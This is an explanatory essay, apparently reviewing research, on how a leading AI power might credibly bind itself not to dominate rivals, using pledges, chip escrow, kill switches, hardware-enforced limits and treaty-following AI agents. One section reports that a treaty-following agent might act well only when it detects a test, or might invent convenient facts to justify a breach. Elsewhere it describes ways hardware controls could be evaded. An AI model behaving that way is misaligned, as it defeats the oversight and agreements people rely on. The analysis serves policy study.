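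The two types do separate in one special case. An aggressive leader may expect to lose some amount r if it leaves its advantage unused, perhaps because the laggard could catch up. If r is at least c, and the penalty for reneging is at least V<sub>D</sub> + c (110 in the example), an aggressive leader would rather fight now than make the promise. Only restrained leaders then promise, so the laggard knows which leaders to trust. But the laggard attacks any leader that doesn't promise, so there is a war whenever the leader is aggressive.

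Patell and Guest also let a restrained leader turn aggressive with probability p before the last step. The laggard then refrains from attacking only if p is no more than c/V<sub>B</sub>. If it would lose 100 from being dominated and 10 from war, for example, it will tolerate a 10 per cent chance. They present this as a way for tied hands to fail, but a penalty of at least V<sub>D</sub> restrains an aggressive leader however it became aggressive. A change of aims matters only if the penalty was too small to begin with, or if a later government values domination more highly than expected.

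### Pledges and laws

The easiest way for a government to bind itself is to make a public pledge. The penalty for breaking the pledge is mostly damage to the government's reputation, which is unlikely to be enough to prevent a breach. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if they benefited from the breach, and foreign governments might no longer be able to.

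Congress could also make the promise harder to break by tightening its control over the use of force. At present a president who starts a limited operation has to report it within 48 hours and end it within 60 days, unless Congress approves. The Obama administration argued that its air strikes on Libya in 2011 weren't "hostilities" under this rule. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required the president to consult Congress before a "significant armed conflict", which it defined as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting, or expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might fall outside that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

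Patell and Guest suggest other modest steps, such as appointing officials known for restraint and letting more members of Congress oversee secret weapons programmes. They concede that new rules for AI-derived weapons could also lead a rival to think such weapons are on the way.

### Chips in a third country

In an escrow, a third party holds assets that the owner forfeits if it breaks a promise. The penalty doesn't depend on angry voters or foreign opinion, and in principle the parties can make it as large as they like.

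Money makes a poor deposit because, if the third party returns it on a fixed date, an aggressive leader can wait until then and attack the next day. Patell and Guest therefore suggest depositing computing power instead. The leader would place many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. The deposit could be permanent, since the leader would lose little by leaving the chips there. If the leader reneged, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

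Setting the size of the deposit is difficult. Suppose the leader values all its advanced chips at 150 and V<sub>D</sub> is 100. It would have to keep two thirds of the chips abroad, and even that might not be enough if it could replace them within a few months. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the leader's economy grows, or using things AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, though these seem very unlikely to stop a government on the verge of world domination.

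The most serious risk is that the leader takes its chips back from the host by force, since a state strong enough to overpower its rival may also be strong enough to do this. The host could reduce this risk by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on the laggard, which would force the leader to strike both countries at once. This would require the host to recognise the attack quickly, and a covert campaign to bring down the laggard's government might go unnoticed for months.

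The host would also gain power over the leader. It could demand money to keep the chips running, much as a supplier can demand more from a customer that depends on it. The laggard could also bribe the host to declare a violation. A credible host would have to resist pressure from both sides, which few countries can do.

### Weapons that can fire only in defence

In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits that prevent or restrict their use for attack. For example, a weapon might stay locked until its sensors detected an attack on its owner. If most of its weapons worked this way, the leader could defend itself but would struggle to launch a first strike.

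Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorised use, which suggests that states can put reliable limits on a weapon. But those locks protect a government from its own officers and don't stop the government itself from using the weapon.

Deception is the main weakness of active shields. The leader could feed its own sensors false evidence of an attack to unlock the weapons, and the laggard could try to hide a real attack to keep them locked. When the two sides negotiated the conditions for unlocking, each would have a reason to favour tests it secretly knew how to fool.

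A weapon that followed a simpler rule would be harder to fool. Patell and Guest mention a Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, that would disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. It would only have to determine its location, not who had started the war. But such a missile couldn't retaliate against the rival either, so a state that relied on it would weaken its own nuclear deterrent.

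The laggard would also have to confirm that nobody had removed the limits and that the leader wasn't building ordinary weapons elsewhere. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider training a drone's AI to take no part in offensive action, which they count among their most speculative ideas. They point out that it's unclear whether a state is acting defensively when it attacks missiles on its enemy's territory. In a war, the owner might replace the drone's AI chip with an unrestricted one.

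### Automatic losses after an attack

The leader could arrange to lose something valuable if it attacked, instead of locking its weapons in advance. In Patell and Guest's simplest example, a switch would cut the power to crucial military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. No foreign host would have to decide whether to act, and the leader would have no chips to recover from abroad. The Iran deal's "snapback" of UN sanctions was similar in form, though a government's complaint triggered it.

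An automatic penalty gives the laggard a reason to fake an attack. If it could forge convincing evidence of an American strike, it could switch off American data centres and then launch its own strike. Patell and Guest think that forging an authenticated message may be harder than jamming one to keep an active shield locked. But fooling a radar or seismic sensor into registering an attack may be easier than hiding a real one. Harack and colleagues similarly worry that an adversary might turn emergency shutdown systems for AI against their owner in a war or an industrial contest.

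A temporary lock would do less harm after a false alarm than permanent destruction, but it would also be a smaller penalty. A human override would help with errors too, though a leader that had gained a decisive advantage might find a way to use it.

The leader could also build new AI systems and weapons with no link to the switch, though the extra cost would discourage this somewhat. Patell and Guest mention a much more speculative remedy, a trigger that would also respond to attempts to build such systems. This would require monitoring that could detect those attempts.

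### Chips that enforce the agreed limits

Aarne and Petrie study flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which would build the limit into the AI chips themselves. Each chip would have a "guarantee processor" in a protective casing that disabled the chip if anyone tampered with it. The processor could just help the chip's owner prove how they had used it, or it could block forbidden computations.

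In the stronger version, the chips would accept new rules only if all or most of the participating governments signed them cryptographically. Suppose the leader in the data-centre example ends the deal in its third year. It can send the inspectors home, but the chips in its ten data centres still won't train a model above the agreed size. To get around the limit, it would have to break the chips' protection or make unrestricted chips, and making new chips would give the laggard some time to react. However, a limit on size would not stop the leader from finding better training methods.

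The parties also need a way to stop anyone from staying on old rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each set of rules should expire, after which a chip locks unless its owner has installed the next set. But a government could then shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign the next set. To avoid this, a majority could have the power to extend the old rules, but some members might then publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly signing an extension for their own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest technical ways to prevent this, but leave the details to later research.

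The system could also be designed to give each bloc a veto. If each could disable much of the other's computing power, the one that was behind could threaten to do so unless the leader slowed down or shared its technology. Aarne and Petrie liken this to a less explosive version of mutual assured AI malfunction.

Since neither side would trust the other's chips, each device could contain two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock if their outputs differed. Independent laboratories would also test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one device in a thousand, a factory that compromised 1,000 devices would have about a 63 per cent chance of getting caught. If it compromised only one, the chance would be 0.1 per cent, and one compromised device may be enough to extract a finished model.

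The most worrying failure is one in which only one side escapes the rules. If the leader found a flaw that freed its own chips, it could refuse to sign the repair, leaving only the laggard bound. Aarne and Petrie admit that even the possibility of this might make such an agreement unacceptable to major states. A state could also stockpile old chips that lack guarantee processors.

Aarne and Petrie model the temptation to cheat with a simple condition. Keeping the deal is worth 1, while losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Neither side gains by cheating first if

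U × (1 − P) × W < 1,

where U is the value of winning, P is the chance that the renewed race ends in catastrophe, and W is the chance that the first to cheat would otherwise win. With U at 1.5 and P at 10 per cent, the deal holds as long as W is below about 74 per cent. With U at 2, the limit falls to about 56 per cent. Aarne and Petrie say that U could be anywhere from 2 to 10 for a government that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount. At 10, cheating would pay even with a one-in-eight chance of winning. (The appendix also gives 1/U as the value of P above which cheating never pays, but the condition implies 1 − 1/U.)

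Aarne and Petrie conclude from this that an agreement based only on verification may be more stable than one built into the chips. If the leader cheats under a verification agreement, the laggard can start racing as soon as it finds out. If the chips enforce the rules, the laggard must first work out how to unlock its own. The agreement built into the chips is more stable if a very brief burst of forbidden computing could bring a decisive gain, because the laggard would then have no time to respond. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie thought such a fast gain was not particularly plausible, since the leader might have to finish within hours.

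None of this is ready for use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) acknowledges significant technical challenges but argues that partial versions could still be useful.

### AI systems that refuse

Developers already write documents, often called model specifications, that describe how an AI system should behave, and train the system to follow them. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to these documents. Even if Washington could easily reverse this change, it would still be a weak signal of American intentions. If every American system reliably refused to help violate another country's sovereignty, that would be close to a guarantee.

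Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, develop a similar idea for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A treaty-following agent would obey its government unless an order would breach a particular treaty. Suppose an official in the data-centre example tells an agent to prepare a training run above the agreed size. The agent would look for relevant clauses, compare plausible interpretations and, if necessary, consult rulings by a body the parties had appointed. It would then estimate the likelihood of a breach and refuse if the estimate exceeded a preset level.

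AI systems are quite good at some of this work. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in a leading international law competition for students, and the arguments received average to superior scores. However, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that AI models could describe the correct method for identifying customary international law but didn't apply it in reaching their own answers.

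An agent that understood the treaty perfectly might still break it. *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a technical gap in assuming that the agent's reasoning will end in a refusal. The agent could behave well only when it detected a test. It could also reach a convenient answer by assuming unlikely facts, such as that the training run was for weather forecasting. Or the official could give the job to another department whose agents had not been trained to follow the treaty.

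Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the parties test the AI agents together until they agree on how the agents behave, and publish the instructions that guide them. Independent lawyers could make the final decision on what the treaty means. But each government would have to prove that it was using the agents it had tested. Anyone with a model's weights can also cheaply undo much of its training.

It may be safer to enforce the limits from outside the agent. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) presents a software framework that enforces agreed constraints throughout an agent's dealings with a system, so the parties don't have to trust each other's agents. The framework is meant for agents that buy services and delegate work. A state that owned the whole system could presumably run its agents somewhere else.

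AI systems increasingly help build their successors, so a promise that binds today's system does little if that system can help create an unrestricted one. Patell and Guest describe a chain in which each system would help build the next only if the next carried the same guarantee. They warn that this would be very hard to achieve and also dangerous. Developers may need to correct a system's goals after finding a mistake, and a method that made respect for sovereignty permanent could make a bad principle permanent too. Even a perfect chain might not be enough, because a system that refused to design weapons could still make discoveries in chemistry or materials science that people used in weapons.

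Better ways to commit would also make threats more believable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that commitments made possible by AI could enable extortion and brinkmanship. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni considers two AIs dividing a resource. If one irrevocably demands half and the other 70 per cent, bargaining fails and they may end up in conflict. If others know that a leader can bind itself, they might also demand promises that go far beyond leaving its rivals alone.

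### Giving up a little at a time

Some deals between rivals need no large penalty for cheating because neither side risks much at any one time. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described two parties who each agree to give $1 million to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first may be cheated, but if they split the payments into many small ones, each can test the other's good faith while risking little money and stop at the first missed payment. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a similar approach to the Cold War, in which one superpower would begin with small concessions, announce them in advance and invite the other to respond in kind.

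In the data-centre deal, the leader could open one of its ten data centres each quarter while the laggard closed a tenth of its crash programme. If the leader stopped after the third data centre, the laggard would still have most of its programme. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines the reverse, where states begin with a strict limit on training and raise it gradually as conditions are met. Aarne and Petrie suggest a way to build this into chips, which would accept new rules only if they were looser than the old ones.

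The method relies on the value of future exchanges. Suppose that in each exchange a party gives up something worth 5 and receives something worth 8. A party that takes the 8 without giving anything keeps the 5, but the exchanges then end and it loses the gain of 3 from each later one. If both parties know which exchange will be the last, each will want to cheat on it, then on the one before, and so on back to the first. If there is no fixed end, the exchanges can continue.

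A sudden jump in capability can end the exchanges at any time, because the party that makes it no longer needs the other. If there is a 10 per cent chance of this after each exchange, a party can expect about nine more, worth 3 each or 27 in total, so it has no reason to cheat to save 5. If the chance is 50 per cent, it can expect only one more, worth 3, and it cheats. Cheating becomes the better choice when the chance rises above 37.5 per cent. Making each exchange smaller doesn't change this threshold, because it reduces the gains from cheating and from continuing in the same proportion. More frequent exchanges do help, because a jump is less likely in the shorter time between them. If there is a 50 per cent chance of a jump within six months, the chance within one month is only about 11 per cent, so monthly exchanges could work where half-yearly ones would fail. Each side would then have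 to confirm the other's compliance every month.

Some concessions can't be divided or reversed. A training method may be useless until the recipient has every piece. The economists Ben Lockwood and Jonathan Thomas studied partners who could increase their cooperation but never reduce it. They found in 2002 that cooperation should grow gradually but typically stops short of the best level, however patient the partners are.

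Finke assumes that members would comply with such an agreement mainly to protect their reputations, and suggests four months' notice for withdrawal. The fastest construction of a leading data centre took about that long, so the notice period would let members respond if an outsider started building one. But Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, and a laggard would spend more than half of that time waiting for the notice to run out. A breakthrough in training methods might also require no construction.

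### How much reassurance is enough?

Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably fail against a rival that was certain both that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use that advantage for trampling. But they think real governments will be unsure about both, and that partial reassurance may be enough to prevent an attack.

Patell and Guest are right about this in some cases, as their own game shows. If the laggard would lose 10 from war and 100 from domination, it will accept a risk of domination of up to 10 per cent rather than attack. Suppose it sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the leader will get one if so, and an 80 per cent chance that the leader would then use it to dominate. The combined risk is 20 per cent, so the laggard attacks. If laws, pledges and an escrow reduce the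 last estimate to 40 per cent, the risk falls to 10 per cent and the laggard can wait, even though it still has serious doubts about the leader.

The result depends heavily on how much the laggard would lose by attacking. If it would lose 50 in a war, it would have waited even without reassurance. If it could sabotage the leader's data centres and lose only 2, it would accept a risk of at most 2 per cent, and partial measures would hardly ever be enough. In the game, an attack always works, which makes attacking look more attractive than it would be in practice.

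Reassurance measures can also backfire if they convince the laggard that a decisive advantage is coming. If they cut the last estimate from 80 to 50 per cent but raise each of the other two from 50 to 65 per cent, the risk rises slightly, from 20 to 21 per cent.

A bigger difficulty is that measures that were enough a few years earlier may stop being enough as the leader gets closer to a decisive advantage. The laggard may become 95 per cent sure both that such an advantage is possible and that the leader will get it. It would then hold back only if it saw no more than an 11 per cent chance that the leader would use the advantage to dominate. Patell and Guest reply that the measures might need to last only until the laggard catches up or gains some other strength. But Aarne and Petrie point out that a laggard that accepts a promise to respect its sovereignty may later be far behind, with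 much less bargaining power. While it still has leverage, it may prefer to demand a limit on how far ahead the leader can get.
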